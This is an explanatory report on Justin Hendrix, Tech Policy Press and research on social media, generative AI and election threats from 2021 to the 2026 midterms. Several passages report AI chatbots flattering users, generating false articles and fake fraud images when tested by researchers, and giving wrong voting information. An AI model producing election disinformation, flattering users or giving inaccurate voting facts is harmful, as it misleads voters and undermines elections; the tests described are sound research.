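# Justin Hendrix on generative AI, elections and threats to democracy

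## Who Justin Hendrix is and what Tech Policy Press does

Justin Hendrix is the chief executive and editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy. He writes mainly about the power that technology companies hold over public life, and since 2023 his subjects have included generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. In *Safeguarding AI* (2023), he and Paul M. Barrett of New York University (NYU) argued that the best way to prepare for existential risk from AI (the possibility that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) is to regulate the harms already visible, according to a summary by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In February 2024 the two of them and a third author ranked the distribution of false, hateful and violent posts on social media as a greater threat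 to that year's elections than the creation of content with AI, according to the center's summary of *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections*. Such content includes deepfakes (synthetic or altered audio, images or video showing real people saying or doing what they did not). The spread of harmful posts is a much older problem, and Hendrix had spent the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 working on it.

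Hendrix came to the subject from the business side of journalism. He spent more than a decade at The Economist, where his roles included vice president for business development and innovation, and then ran NYC Media Lab, which connected New York universities with media companies. He holds a master's degree in technology commercialization from the University of Texas at Austin. Just Security's author page *Justin Hendrix* also lists him as an associate research scientist and adjunct professor at NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, and as a member of the board of editors of Just Security, a law and national security publication associated with NYU's law school. While at the Media Lab, he and faculty from five universities developed the course "Tech, Media & Democracy," which settled what he wanted to do next, according to Digital Content Next's speaker profile *Justin Hendrix*. His reports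 draw together other people's experiments, press investigations and interviews, so the strength of his claims depends largely on the research he cites.

### How Tech Policy Press works

Hendrix and Bryan Jones, who now chairs the board, founded Tech Policy Press in 2020. It grew out of an earlier venture called Protego Press and published more than 300 pieces by 100 authors in its first year. Its stated purpose is to "advance a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy," which leaves plenty of room for disagreement about how to do so. Its listed concerns start with concentration of power and include surveillance, labor, racism and elections.

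Staff members and fellows report news, and outside contributors write much of the rest. Tech Policy Press sorts submissions into analysis, which explains a policy or a piece of research, and perspective, which argues for a position. Contributors are unpaid, must disclose relevant affiliations and funding, and may not submit work that generative AI substantially wrote. Hendrix also writes a weekly newsletter and hosts a podcast, whose transcripts appear on the site under his name. Hendrix (2023), *Results of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, is a transcript of his interview with congressional investigators, and most of the opinions in it are theirs.

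Contributors to Tech Policy Press disagree with one another. The newsletter *Countering Authoritarianism and the Rise of AI Dictatorships* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a piece by Adriana Abdenur, co-president of the Global Fund for a New Economy, who writes about Brazil and argues that AI safety starts with everyday harms, not existential ones. The same issue lists Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University and the former diplomat Carl Schonander. They see Claude Mythos, a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, as confirmation that Washington and Beijing need to cooperate on reducing AI risk, and they urge President Trump to propose government talks. Eli Lehrer, president of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more optimistic than the others. He thinks AI will not make humans obsolete and will make it far easier to turn ideas into reality. Hendrix summarizes all of these pieces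 without endorsing any.

An article on the site is therefore poor evidence of what Hendrix himself thinks. But the editors have sole discretion over what runs, so recurring topics do indicate what they consider important.

The founders paid most of the early costs, with small donations from individuals. Foundation support came later, starting with 2022 grants from Knight and the Omidyar Network. Omidyar's grant was for research on encrypted messaging. The Emerson Collective also supported Hendrix personally that year through a fellowship. Reset.tech, which funds work on technology and democracy, added its support in 2023. By 2025 the supporters were Reset.tech, MacArthur, Knight, Ford, Omidyar and the search company DuckDuckGo. The MacArthur Foundation's grant page *Tech Policy Press* lists $300,000 over two years from 2024 and $600,000 over three years from 2026. The second award is for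 general operations as the publication expands its work on AI.

Tech Policy Press says that donors have no say in editorial decisions, and it acknowledges that it sometimes publishes people whose employers share its funders. DuckDuckGo has the clearest commercial stake of the donors, because it competes with Google and would gain from tighter rules on Google. The foundations have no comparable product to sell, but they tend to support organizations that want more oversight of technology companies, so the site will probably give that position more room than a trade publication would.

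### The 2021 report on polarization

Hendrix's most developed account of social media before ChatGPT is in two reports for the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, where Barrett was deputy director. The first, *Fueling the Fire* (Barrett, Hendrix and Sims, 2021), examines whether social media makes American politics more polarized, which Facebook's executives were then firmly denying. It concludes that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube were neither the original nor the main cause of polarization, but that use of the platforms intensifies it. Polarization had already been rising for decades, helped along by the realignment of the parties, talk radio and cable television.

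They meant "affective" polarization, in which people who might once have thought their political opponents merely wrong come to see them as abhorrent and dangerous. Researchers measure it with a "feeling thermometer" running from 0 (cold) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (warm). Americans' ratings of the opposing party fell from 48 in the 1970s to 20 in 2020.

The proposed mechanism does not depend on malice. Advertising supplied 98 percent of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020, and advertisers pay for attention. Engineers therefore design ranking algorithms to favor posts that hold attention and attract likes and shares. Posts that stir fear or indignation toward the other side do well on these measures and spread further. Facebook disputed this account, saying that pushing users toward extreme content was not in its financial interest.

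The authors reviewed more than 50 studies and interviewed more than 40 people. In the experiment closest to their question, the Stanford economist Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for a month around the 2018 midterm elections and compared them with a control group, 2,743 people in all. Those who stayed off became less polarized in their views on policy, but their affective polarization, the subject of the report, did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

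Two more of Gentzkow's studies offer evidence against social media as a long-run cause of polarization. Between 1996 and 2016, polarization grew most among Americans aged 65 and over, who used the internet least. In a comparison of nine democracies over four decades, affective polarization fell in five, although all nine had the internet. Barrett and colleagues replied that these trends largely predate Donald Trump's presidency and that the effect may have grown since then, which Gentzkow told them was possible. Their reply is fair, because the older studies can't rule out a later increase, but it adds no evidence that one occurred.

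Barrett and colleagues found further support in Facebook's own documents and actions. In a slide from a 2018 internal presentation, which The Wall Street Journal obtained, company analysts warned that Facebook's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." After the 2020 election, Facebook briefly gave authoritative news publishers more weight in users' feeds. Barrett and colleagues reasoned that a company would not work to reduce polarization on its platform unless the platform contributed to it. A Facebook official told them instead that the company acts from a sense of responsibility even without definitive evidence. The slide is better evidence than the feed change because it records what the company's own analysts had concluded.

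Researchers later produced stronger causal evidence in a study that Science published in November 2025. They used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, in real time. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, called the study some of the clearest causal evidence so far that algorithms shape political polarization. Unlike an experiment in which people leave Facebook for a month, this experiment tests the effect of the ranking itself.

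Most of the remedies in the 2021 report are changes to the companies' internal systems. Barrett and colleagues wanted platforms to measure polarization and adjust their algorithms to reduce it year-round, not only in emergencies, and to disclose what they were doing so that nobody could mistake the changes for political manipulation. They also wanted Facebook, Twitter and YouTube each to double their number of content moderators, who decide whether to remove, label, demote or leave up what users post, and to hire them as employees, not contractors. They wanted Congress to require disclosure about how algorithms work and to let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforce standards for the industry.

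### The 2022 report on YouTube

The second report covered YouTube, which researchers had largely neglected, partly because video is expensive to analyze and partly because YouTube released little data. Barrett and Hendrix (2022) took their title, *A Platform 'Weaponized'*, from an open letter in which more than 80 fact-checking organizations called YouTube a major conduit of misinformation (false information of any kind) and disinformation (falsehoods that people spread knowingly to mislead). Barrett and Hendrix mainly argued that YouTube had done too little to stop such exploitation, and that its search function and payments to video makers mattered as well as its recommendations.

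At the time, public criticism centered on the "rabbit hole," the idea that automatic recommendations lead viewers from ordinary politics to ever more extreme videos. Barrett and Hendrix discussed the evidence against it at length. After changing its recommendation system in 2019, YouTube reported that Americans spent 70 percent less time watching recommended "borderline" videos from channels they did not subscribe to. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that by May 2020 the reduction in conspiratorial recommendations had shrunk to 40 percent. A University of Pennsylvania team that followed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans found little evidence that recommendations drove attention to far-right videos. An NYU team studying 760 Americans found that recommendations pushed users very mildly toward conservative content on average, and that a small fraction of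 users ended up seeing only relatively extreme recommendations.

Annie Chen and Brendan Nyhan of Dartmouth College found that about one in ten of their subjects had watched at least one video from an extremist channel. These viewers had usually sought out the videos through searches or subscriptions, rather than being steered to them unsuspectingly by YouTube.

The argument was also about money. A YouTube creator with 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing a year can apply for a share of advertising revenue, typically up to 55 percent. YouTube can withdraw that income from creators who break its rules. A Cornell Tech team that examined 136,000 channels found that this penalty was weakened because 61 percent of "alt-right" and misogynist creators were directing their followers to other sites, where they sold merchandise or collected donations.

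Barrett and Hendrix were most persuasive about missing data. YouTube estimated that in late 2021 between 0.12 and 0.14 percent of views were of videos that broke its rules. At 0.12 percent, every billion views would include 1.2 million views of rule-breaking videos, and users watch a billion hours a day. YouTube did not publish its total number of views, so nobody outside the company could calculate how many views these videos received. More than 80 percent of its traffic came from outside the United States, where there was even less research. The report describes serious abuse in Brazil, India, South Korea and Myanmar but does not measure how common it was.

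The proposed remedies followed from that gap. YouTube should explain how its algorithms weigh different criteria, give researchers random samples of videos, and enlarge its human review staff. The FTC should be able to compel disclosure and require fair procedures in content moderation. Barrett's center initially favored self-regulation, in part to avoid conflict with the First Amendment, and called for federal oversight only after it judged the companies' reforms inadequate.

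Both reports thank Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Open Society Foundations for supporting the center's work on technology. Newmark founded the classified-advertising site Craigslist, and the financier George Soros, a prominent donor to liberal causes, founded Open Society. This funding is relevant to the authors' 2021 conclusion that the American right has driven polarization much more than the left, but it does not show that the conclusion is wrong. The studies behind it are public, other universities produced most of them, and the authors included several results that weaken their case. Such funding is more likely to influence which companies a center investigates than the results of a Stanford experiment.

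### Writing on January 6

Hendrix has been harsher under his own name. In *FBI Director Testimony Makes Clear Why January 6th Commission Should Investigate* (Hendrix, 2021), written two months after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, he asked for an official inquiry into the platforms' "design decisions" as well as the rioters' messages. He pointed out that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly warned of civil unrest in September 2020, days after the company's data scientists told executives that calls to violence filled most of its leading political groups. Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, one of the experts Hendrix consulted, said investigators should request the number of users who saw recommendations for groups tied to the attack, and the number who joined through a recommendation rather than a search or an invitation. Hendrix disclosed that he taught a course with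 Naaman.

That September a congressman asked at a hearing whether Facebook's staff could have known what was coming. Hendrix (2021) answered in *Yes, Rep. Casten. Facebook anticipated violence on January 6th*, drawing on a book by the New York Times reporters Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang. They describe security staff warning executives of possible violence and the executives meeting that day to plan for it. Hendrix cautioned that knowing violence was possible is less than knowing enough to alert the government, and that Facebook had not answered his questions about whether it sent any warning. He was blunter about Facebook's leaders, making clear that he did not think they could be trusted to run a network of three billion people. The polarization report, published the same month, had been milder. Foreknowledge bears on the executives' responsibility, but it cannot show how much Facebook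 contributed to the attack. Investigators would have needed the figures Naaman described to determine that.

The public never got them from the House committee that investigated the January 6 attack, although it subpoenaed Meta, Alphabet, Twitter and Reddit. After the committee finished, Hendrix (2022) observed in *The Final January 6th Report on the Role of Social Media* that its members had written at length about Trump's use of Twitter and about planning on fringe sites, but had made no explicit judgment on whether the platforms could have done more. In January 2024, on the third anniversary of the attack, he wrote Just Security's *Introduction to Expert Statements on Role of Extremism*. By then the major platforms had restored Trump's accounts and dropped rules against false claims about the 2020 election. With the next presidential election ten months away, Hendrix described them as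 seeming "ambivalent about their role in protecting democracy."

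## The 2024 elections: were social media platforms a bigger threat than AI?

Before Hendrix and his co-authors ranked social media above AI as a threat to elections, he and Barrett described AI-made propaganda as a serious danger. In *Safeguarding AI*, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights published in June 2023, they listed disinformation among eight near-term risks of generative AI. They expected large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make propaganda cheaper to produce and harder to spot.

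Barrett and Hendrix compared this prospect with Russia's campaign to disrupt the 2016 US presidential election, in which the Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people to create fake American accounts by hand. They reasoned that a handful of people with a language model could run a much larger operation for a fraction of the cost. A model would also avoid the misused idioms and clumsy cultural references that can reveal that a writer is foreign. They expected firms that sell influence campaigns to adopt the technology too.

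Their most striking evidence came from NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites. Its testers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for articles, social media threads and TV scripts in the style of Russian and Chinese state media, health hoaxers and conspiracy theorists. The model produced false and misleading claims in 100 out of 100 attempts, including an article alleging that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was staged. OpenAI replied that the results might reflect the particular prompts. GPT-4's safeguards did little to stop a user who wanted falsehoods, but the test did not measure how many people would have read or believed them.

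### The February 2024 report

Barrett and Hendrix took up the question of reach eight months later, with Cecely Richard-Carvajal, a fellow at the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections* they accepted that AI made deception easier. They still ranked the spread of harmful posts on social media higher, because the major platforms were dismantling their own defenses. They identified seven risks to the US elections:

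- Platforms were cutting the staff and weakening the rules that protected elections.
- Generative AI was making convincing fakes easier to produce.
- Donald Trump and some of his supporters were degrading political discussion with false claims of fraud and rhetoric that legitimized violence.
- Election workers faced harassment. In a 2023 Brennan Center survey, one in three local election officials had experienced threats or harassment because of their jobs.
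- Conservative activists were challenging voter registrations in bulk. One group had contested some 360,000 in Georgia before the state's January 2021 Senate runoffs, and officials rejected only a few dozen ballots.
- Republican politicians and activists were using subpoenas and lawsuits against people who study misinformation.
- China, Russia and Iran were likely to interfere. Meta had recently removed a Chinese network of 4,789 accounts, which posted in English about US politics.

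Most of these risks start with politicians, activists or foreign governments. The authors blamed Trump above all for the state of political discourse and acknowledged that technology companies could not protect elections alone. Their ranking therefore compares two technological risks and leaves open whether either mattered as much as what political leaders said.

The case against the platforms rested mainly on cuts to election integrity teams, the staff who handle false claims, threats and manipulation around elections. Elon Musk bought X in October 2022 and by the following spring had fired 6,000 people, 80 percent of its employees. In September 2023 he said of the elections team, "Yeah, they're gone." Meta's elections team shrank from more than 300 people to 60 by the November 2022 midterms. The company laid off 21,000 employees in all, nearly a quarter of its workforce. It told Barrett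 and colleagues that many people without "elections" in their job titles still worked on elections, so the drop in the team's size may overstate the loss.

Falling advertising revenue was the main cause of the cuts, according to interviews with current and former industry staff. Yoel Roth, the former head of trust and safety at X, added a political cause, saying that companies that kept doing election work got no support for it and constant pressure to stop. Platforms also loosened their rules. YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 election, and Meta allowed political ads to repeat them.

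Before the 2022 midterms, the advocacy group Global Witness and a research team at NYU submitted ads containing blatant election falsehoods, such as wrong voting dates, to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. TikTok approved 18 of 20, Facebook approved seven of 20, and YouTube rejected them all. TikTok later called the test outdated. The test is the most direct evidence in the report of what gets past a platform's checks, and the gap between the companies suggests that enforcement greatly affects which ads run. But nobody ran it both before and after the companies' layoffs, so it can't show the effect of the layoffs.

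The report also included a December 2023 survey of 1,104 likely voters by the polling firm Dynata. Social media was the most common main source of political news, at 33.8 percent, ahead of cable television at 21.1 percent. Nearly 88 percent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could detect false news on social media. To check a story, 76.8 percent used search engines and 10.5 percent used generative AI apps. These answers show where falsehoods could reach voters, but they don't support the ranking, because the survey measured voters' confidence, not their accuracy.

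The authors gave considerable weight to both sides of the debate over deepfakes. They quoted Dartmouth political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who said in 2023 that there was no convincing case of a deepfake making any difference in politics, but they replied that the United States had not held a national election since ChatGPT's release. They also described an audio clip that appeared on Facebook two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a party leader seemed to discuss buying votes. Fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation, and his party lost.

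They also worried that AI could weaken trust in authentic material. Trump had already dismissed real footage of his gaffes as AI-generated. Researchers call the advantage politicians gain this way the "liar's dividend," and it doesn't require a successful deepfake.

The ten recommendations were split evenly between companies and governments. Several repeated calls from the 2021 and 2022 reports for more content moderators, more disclosure and a stronger FTC. Barrett and colleagues also wanted platforms to pay for more outside fact-checking and prepare for a crisis on the scale of January 6. They proposed automatic "circuit breakers" that would briefly stop algorithms from promoting fast-spreading posts while staff checked them. They urged platforms to remove provably false claims from feeds and keep a copy in a separate archive where nobody could share it. They asked AI companies to label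 all AI-generated content and share information about deceptive fakes, and governments to enforce existing law, strengthen protection for election workers and pay for independent research.

### Three objections

Hany Farid, a University of California, Berkeley, computer scientist who specializes in detecting fakes, thought the skeptics underrated AI. He told Barrett and colleagues that they were looking at "where we are today, not where we are going." In his experiments, people often could not tell AI-made faces from real ones and found the artificial faces particularly trustworthy.

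Just Security's *Multiple Threats Converge to Heighten Disinformation Risks to This Year’s US Elections* (2024) warns that adversaries could use AI to imitate election officials, copy election websites or invent emergencies at polling places. They could also run chatbots that deceive voters in conversations on encrypted services such as WhatsApp, where the company can see little of what people send. Such chatbots are a problem for Hendrix's distinction between creation and distribution, because a chatbot that contacts voters one at a time both creates and distributes disinformation, without needing a recommendation algorithm to find an audience. But Just Security lists AI as one of five reasons for alarm, alongside the platforms' cuts, so it supports the view that several threats combine more than the view that AI is the biggest.

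The opposite criticism is that people worry too much about all kinds of online falsehood. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) makes this criticism about generative AI, but most of its evidence applies equally to social media. Mass persuasion is very hard. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. When researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no change in polarization, turnout or views of the candidates.

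Simon and Altay also point out that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and concentrated in a small group who look for it. More supply has little effect when anyone who wants misinformation can already find plenty. This seriously challenges the idea that platforms mislead a passive public, but it is a weaker objection to the other harms in the 2024 report. A false story that changes almost no votes can still lead a few people to threaten a county clerk. Simon and Altay list intimidation of election officials and voter disenfranchisement among the more pressing threats to democracy, so they and Hendrix largely agree on those points.

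The free speech objection concerns the remedy. House Republicans, led by Jim Jordan of Ohio, investigated contacts between federal officials, platforms and researchers, and alleged that they had worked together to censor conservatives. Missouri and Louisiana made a similar argument in the lawsuit that became Murthy v. Missouri. In September 2023 a federal appeals court largely agreed, finding that officials had sometimes violated the First Amendment by effectively coercing platforms to take down posts, including posts that disputed vaccination policy.

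The best argument for this position is that, even without a conspiracy, a company may find it hard to refuse an official whose government can investigate or regulate it, so a polite request can work as an order. Barrett and colleagues wanted platforms to delete more false political claims and a federal agency to have more power over those platforms. Their chapter on India shows how such power can be abused. The ruling party there gave government committees a veto over moderation decisions, and the government pressed platforms to remove criticism. Barrett and colleagues proposed far milder measures, but said little about how to prevent a future US administration from misusing a stronger regulator.

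They dismissed the House allegations as baseless and emphasized the harm to researchers. Kate Starbird of the University of Washington received death threats after she was named in the investigation. Alex Stamos, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said the university's legal fees were approaching seven figures, according to Just Security.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's ruling in Murthy by six votes to three. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they had not adequately linked the restrictions on their posts to government pressure rather than the platforms' own judgment. The justices did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment, so the decision left officials free to contact platforms without settling when persuasion becomes coercion. Stamos had suggested that Congress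 write down what officials may and may not say to the companies, a sensible alternative to years of litigation.

### What happened in 2024

The best-known deepfake of 2024 was a January call to thousands of New Hampshire voters, in which a cloned voice of President Biden told Democrats to skip the state's primary. The Democratic consultant who commissioned it said he wanted to raise the alarm about AI, and regulators fined him $6 million. The expected wave of similar deceptions never arrived, according to *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* (2024), NPR reporting carried by Michigan Public.

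Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tested the fears systematically in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They classified every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide by whether its makers intended to deceive. They then estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI, for instance with a hired video editor or voice actor.

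Of the 78 cases, 39 showed no deceptive intent. Campaigning was the most common use among them, and one California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. Each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also cited a News Literacy Project count of US election misinformation, in which "cheap fakes," such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut footage, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content.

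The study is limited to cases that somebody noticed, and a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which starts earlier, has 133 entries. Its estimates also cover the cost of one item at a time, whereas the fear in 2023 was about volume. Other counts are consistent with its conclusion, however. Simon and Altay cite a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, of which about one percent contained AI-generated content. They also cite research at the Alan Turing Institute that confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election.

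Interviews with people who run campaigns can show uses of generative AI that the public never sees. For *Political Machines*, Martin, Jackson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 consultants, vendors and other specialists between January and April 2024. They included eight Democratic and four Republican consultants, going by the list in Hendrix (2024), *How Are Political Campaigners in the US Using Generative AI?*, which is also the source for the total. That is the page for a podcast episode in which Hendrix interviewed three of the researchers.

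The main finding of *Forget Deepfakes* (Jackson and Martin, 2024) was that the press had paid too much attention to AI-made content and too little to AI that collects and summarizes voters' views. Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in Pennsylvania, used a robocaller named Ashley that disclosed it was artificial, asked open-ended questions and produced transcripts for analysis. Ashley cost her campaign much less than a two-question poll, which had cost $15,000 in 2023. Its longest conversation with a voter lasted about three minutes.

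These interviews were early, some were with people who sell the tools, and a consultant running a covert smear would be unlikely to volunteer it. A second round of 20 interviews, conducted between October and December 2024, half of them after the US vote, gives some reassurance. Jackson and Harper (2025) reported in *Promise and Peril* that most misuse of AI had not come from campaigns.

AI still had some influence on the mood of the election. Musk shared a fake ad in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire," without telling his followers that its creator had posted it as parody. Farid told NPR after the election that he did not think AI had changed the outcome, but did think it had affected how people thought. The Harris ad also shows why it is hard to say whether creating fakes or distributing them is the bigger threat, since AI was used to clone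 the voice and the platform's owner then shared the ad with his followers.

### Why weak deepfakes do not prove the ranking

Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal compared the threat from platforms with the threat from AI, but the 2024 evidence mostly measures the effects of AI. Deepfakes were rarer and less effective than many people had feared. That doesn't show that platforms did more harm, because none of these studies measured how much harm the staff cuts caused. Both effects could have been small. For persuasion, the experiments that Simon and Altay cite suggest they were, since the findings imply that neither deepfakes nor ordinary false posts are likely to change votes.

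The prevalence of cheap fakes fits the report's view that social media platforms were a bigger problem than AI. But their prevalence doesn't measure their effects, and most of them might have circulated even if Meta had kept all 300 people on its elections team. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Hendrix that distribution is the bottleneck for influence operations, but they put more weight on demand, arguing that people seek out falsehoods that suit what they already believe. If they are right, more moderators would help less than the report assumed.

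AI companies' precautions may also have limited the damage. OpenAI barred political campaigns from using its services and stopped users from generating images of real people, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Panelists at an event described by the Ash Center (2024) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic directed users with election questions to authoritative sources. A low number of fakes under these rules is weak evidence about what would happen without them.

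To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many people saw false election posts before and after the cuts, and how often such posts preceded threats to officials. Outside researchers do not have these figures. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) found the data on AI too limited for definitive conclusions, partly because of poor disclosure in political advertising. The report's prediction that AI would not be the leading threat in 2024 has held up well. Its claim that the platforms would be the leading threat is plausible but unproven.

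### What the platforms did with the advice

Companies made the most progress on the recommendations about AI, although some of their measures came before the report and there is no sign that it prompted the others. TikTok began automatically labeling some AI-generated content, and many of the largest firms signed an accord in Munich on deceptive election content the same month the report came out.

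Barrett and colleagues had praised Meta for funding more than 90 fact-checking groups worldwide and had asked other platforms to do the same. They had also asked Meta to stop exempting politicians from fact-checks. In January 2025, however, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta replaced them with a system modeled on X's Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections to one another's posts.

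The report had already considered Community Notes as an alternative to fact-checkers. X's own research found that people who see a note are less likely to reshare the misinformation, but outside analysts objected that only a small percentage of notes become public and that partisans can manipulate the system. The studies that Simon and Altay review find that fact-checking reliably reduces false beliefs but has a negligible influence on how people feel about candidates or intend to vote. Meta's decision is therefore more likely to leave some users misinformed than to change who wins elections.

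## The 2026 US midterms: chatbots, AI-made advertising and who bears the cost

About half of American adults had used a chatbot before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, up from a third in 2024, and a quarter used one every day, according to a June survey by the Pew Research Center reported by CyberScoop. States United's *AI and Elections* cites another Pew finding that 60 percent of adults said they read the AI summaries above their search results. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes surveys showing that far fewer people knowingly ask chatbots about politics, so the general figures overstate how many voters relied on AI for election advice.

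In 2024 the robocaller Ashley asked voters questions on behalf of a Pennsylvania candidate. By 2026 more campaigns were using chatbots to talk to voters. Bayar (2026) warned in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that these chatbots could give out false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse.

The Trump administration had cut much of the federal support for election security. After Russia tried to break into election systems in 2016, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began offering election officials training and free services, and a separate center shared information about threats among officials, companies and national security agencies. Lawrence Norden, who runs the elections and government program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at NYU, described the losses in a podcast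 interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). He thought new money would not quickly repair the damage, because many election officials no longer trust the federal government and the people they used to work with have left.

But states run American elections, and Hendrix had heard state officials at a recent conference broadly agree that they had made up for the losses and were ready. Norden added that nearly every jurisdiction outside Louisiana now keeps a paper record of each vote. The cuts therefore weakened officials' defenses against threats and rumors more than they put the count itself in doubt.

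### The Brennan Center's tests

Norden and six co-authors published the brief *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* in August 2026. They tested products including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Norden had expected chatbots to become a new source of election conspiracy theories, because they tend to flatter users and give way when users insist.

To test this, the researchers posed as people sympathetic to such theories. They took false claims from the profiles and social media feeds of election deniers, put them to six chatbots, and kept pressing when the chatbots disagreed. The claims covered rigged voting machines, mass fraud, noncitizen voting and similar themes. All six chatbots rejected every theory, a result also reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Norden noticed that the chatbots still flattered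 users, often praising their patriotism before explaining why the claim was wrong. He thinks suspicious people accept corrections more readily when they come this way.

The details were much less reliable. Half the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to a passage of the brief that Hendrix read aloud in the interview. A third had a factual error, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. Some of the errors were small. Claude correctly explained why nobody could rig an election by bribing a single worker, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Norden worried that such errors could discredit an otherwise sound rebuttal.

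An independent study supports the central finding. In June, De la Fuente and colleagues at the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six models leading questions about local election controversies. All six refuted false claims at high rates, and none affirmed them more than 4 percent of the time. Both groups of researchers mostly used familiar themes, so models could draw on years of material from fact-checkers and courts.

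Every AI tool in the Brennan Center study produced at least some convincing fake images showing evidence of election fraud. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one of six companies had made real safety improvements when the researchers repeated the image tests in October. That company appears to have been OpenAI, since Ahmed credits ChatGPT with switching from occasional realistic fakes to cartoons.

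Most of the chatbots also failed to recognize AI-made images, even their own. Some attributed fake pictures to real events or photographers. People also struggle with this task. American adults correctly identify images from recent models only 54 percent of the time, close to chance, according to Das in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*. A voter who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may therefore come away with false confidence.

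A California law that took effect on August 2 requires large providers to put machine-detectable labels in AI-generated content and to offer the public free detection tools. But the law does not require the labels to be readable by other companies' tools, and *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots do not look for labels at all. Gemini was the exception in the Brennan Center's later tests. It checked the image's embedded data, became more accurate, and told users when the data was inconclusive. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* covers thirteen companies and concludes that their tools need work.

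### Questions about how to vote

Wrong deadlines are a more immediate problem for most voters than conspiracy theories. De la Fuente and colleagues asked their six models ordinary questions about registration, identification and mail ballots in ten states, in English and Spanish. Of the English answers, 29 percent were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Outdated and wrong answers, the kinds most likely to keep someone from voting, made up 12 percent. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

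OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time in English, compared with 64 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 61 percent for Muse Spark. Every model did worse in Spanish, and the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 percent in English to 55 percent. The researchers tested the free default models and asked each question once, in states they had chosen partly because the rules were changing. They reached five of the six models through developer connections, which can lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps. The results are therefore more useful as a warning about difficult cases than as an estimate of what the average voter saw.

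States United, a group that works on election administration, found far fewer outright errors. In late 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9 percent of Google AI's contained a verifiable error. In early 2026, the group found no verifiable errors from either product in 402 responses, which mainly covered three states. But ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4 percent of its responses, and it left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of answers about who was running for governor.

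Just before the vote, Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides that found error rates as high as 48 percent. The task probably explains much of the gap between zero and 48 percent, because a full voter guide has many more facts to get wrong than an answer about a registration deadline. Some chatbots also recommended candidates, according to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

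### What Hendrix pressed Norden on

Hendrix called the Brennan Center's findings a bit of good news and a bit of bad. Most of his questions were about conditions the tests could not reproduce, starting with false claims too new for a chatbot to know about. Norden answered that election conspiracy theories are rarely new. He said he would bet that those in 2026 would repeat the themes of 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024, such as stuffed ballot boxes or ballots that suddenly appear after the polls close, and chatbots can already answer those.

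The other evidence is mixed. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives more often than AI search summaries did, and that Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk them most of the time. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after it published corrections. The errors that persisted after the corrections suggest that a claim's newness only partly explains why models repeat it.

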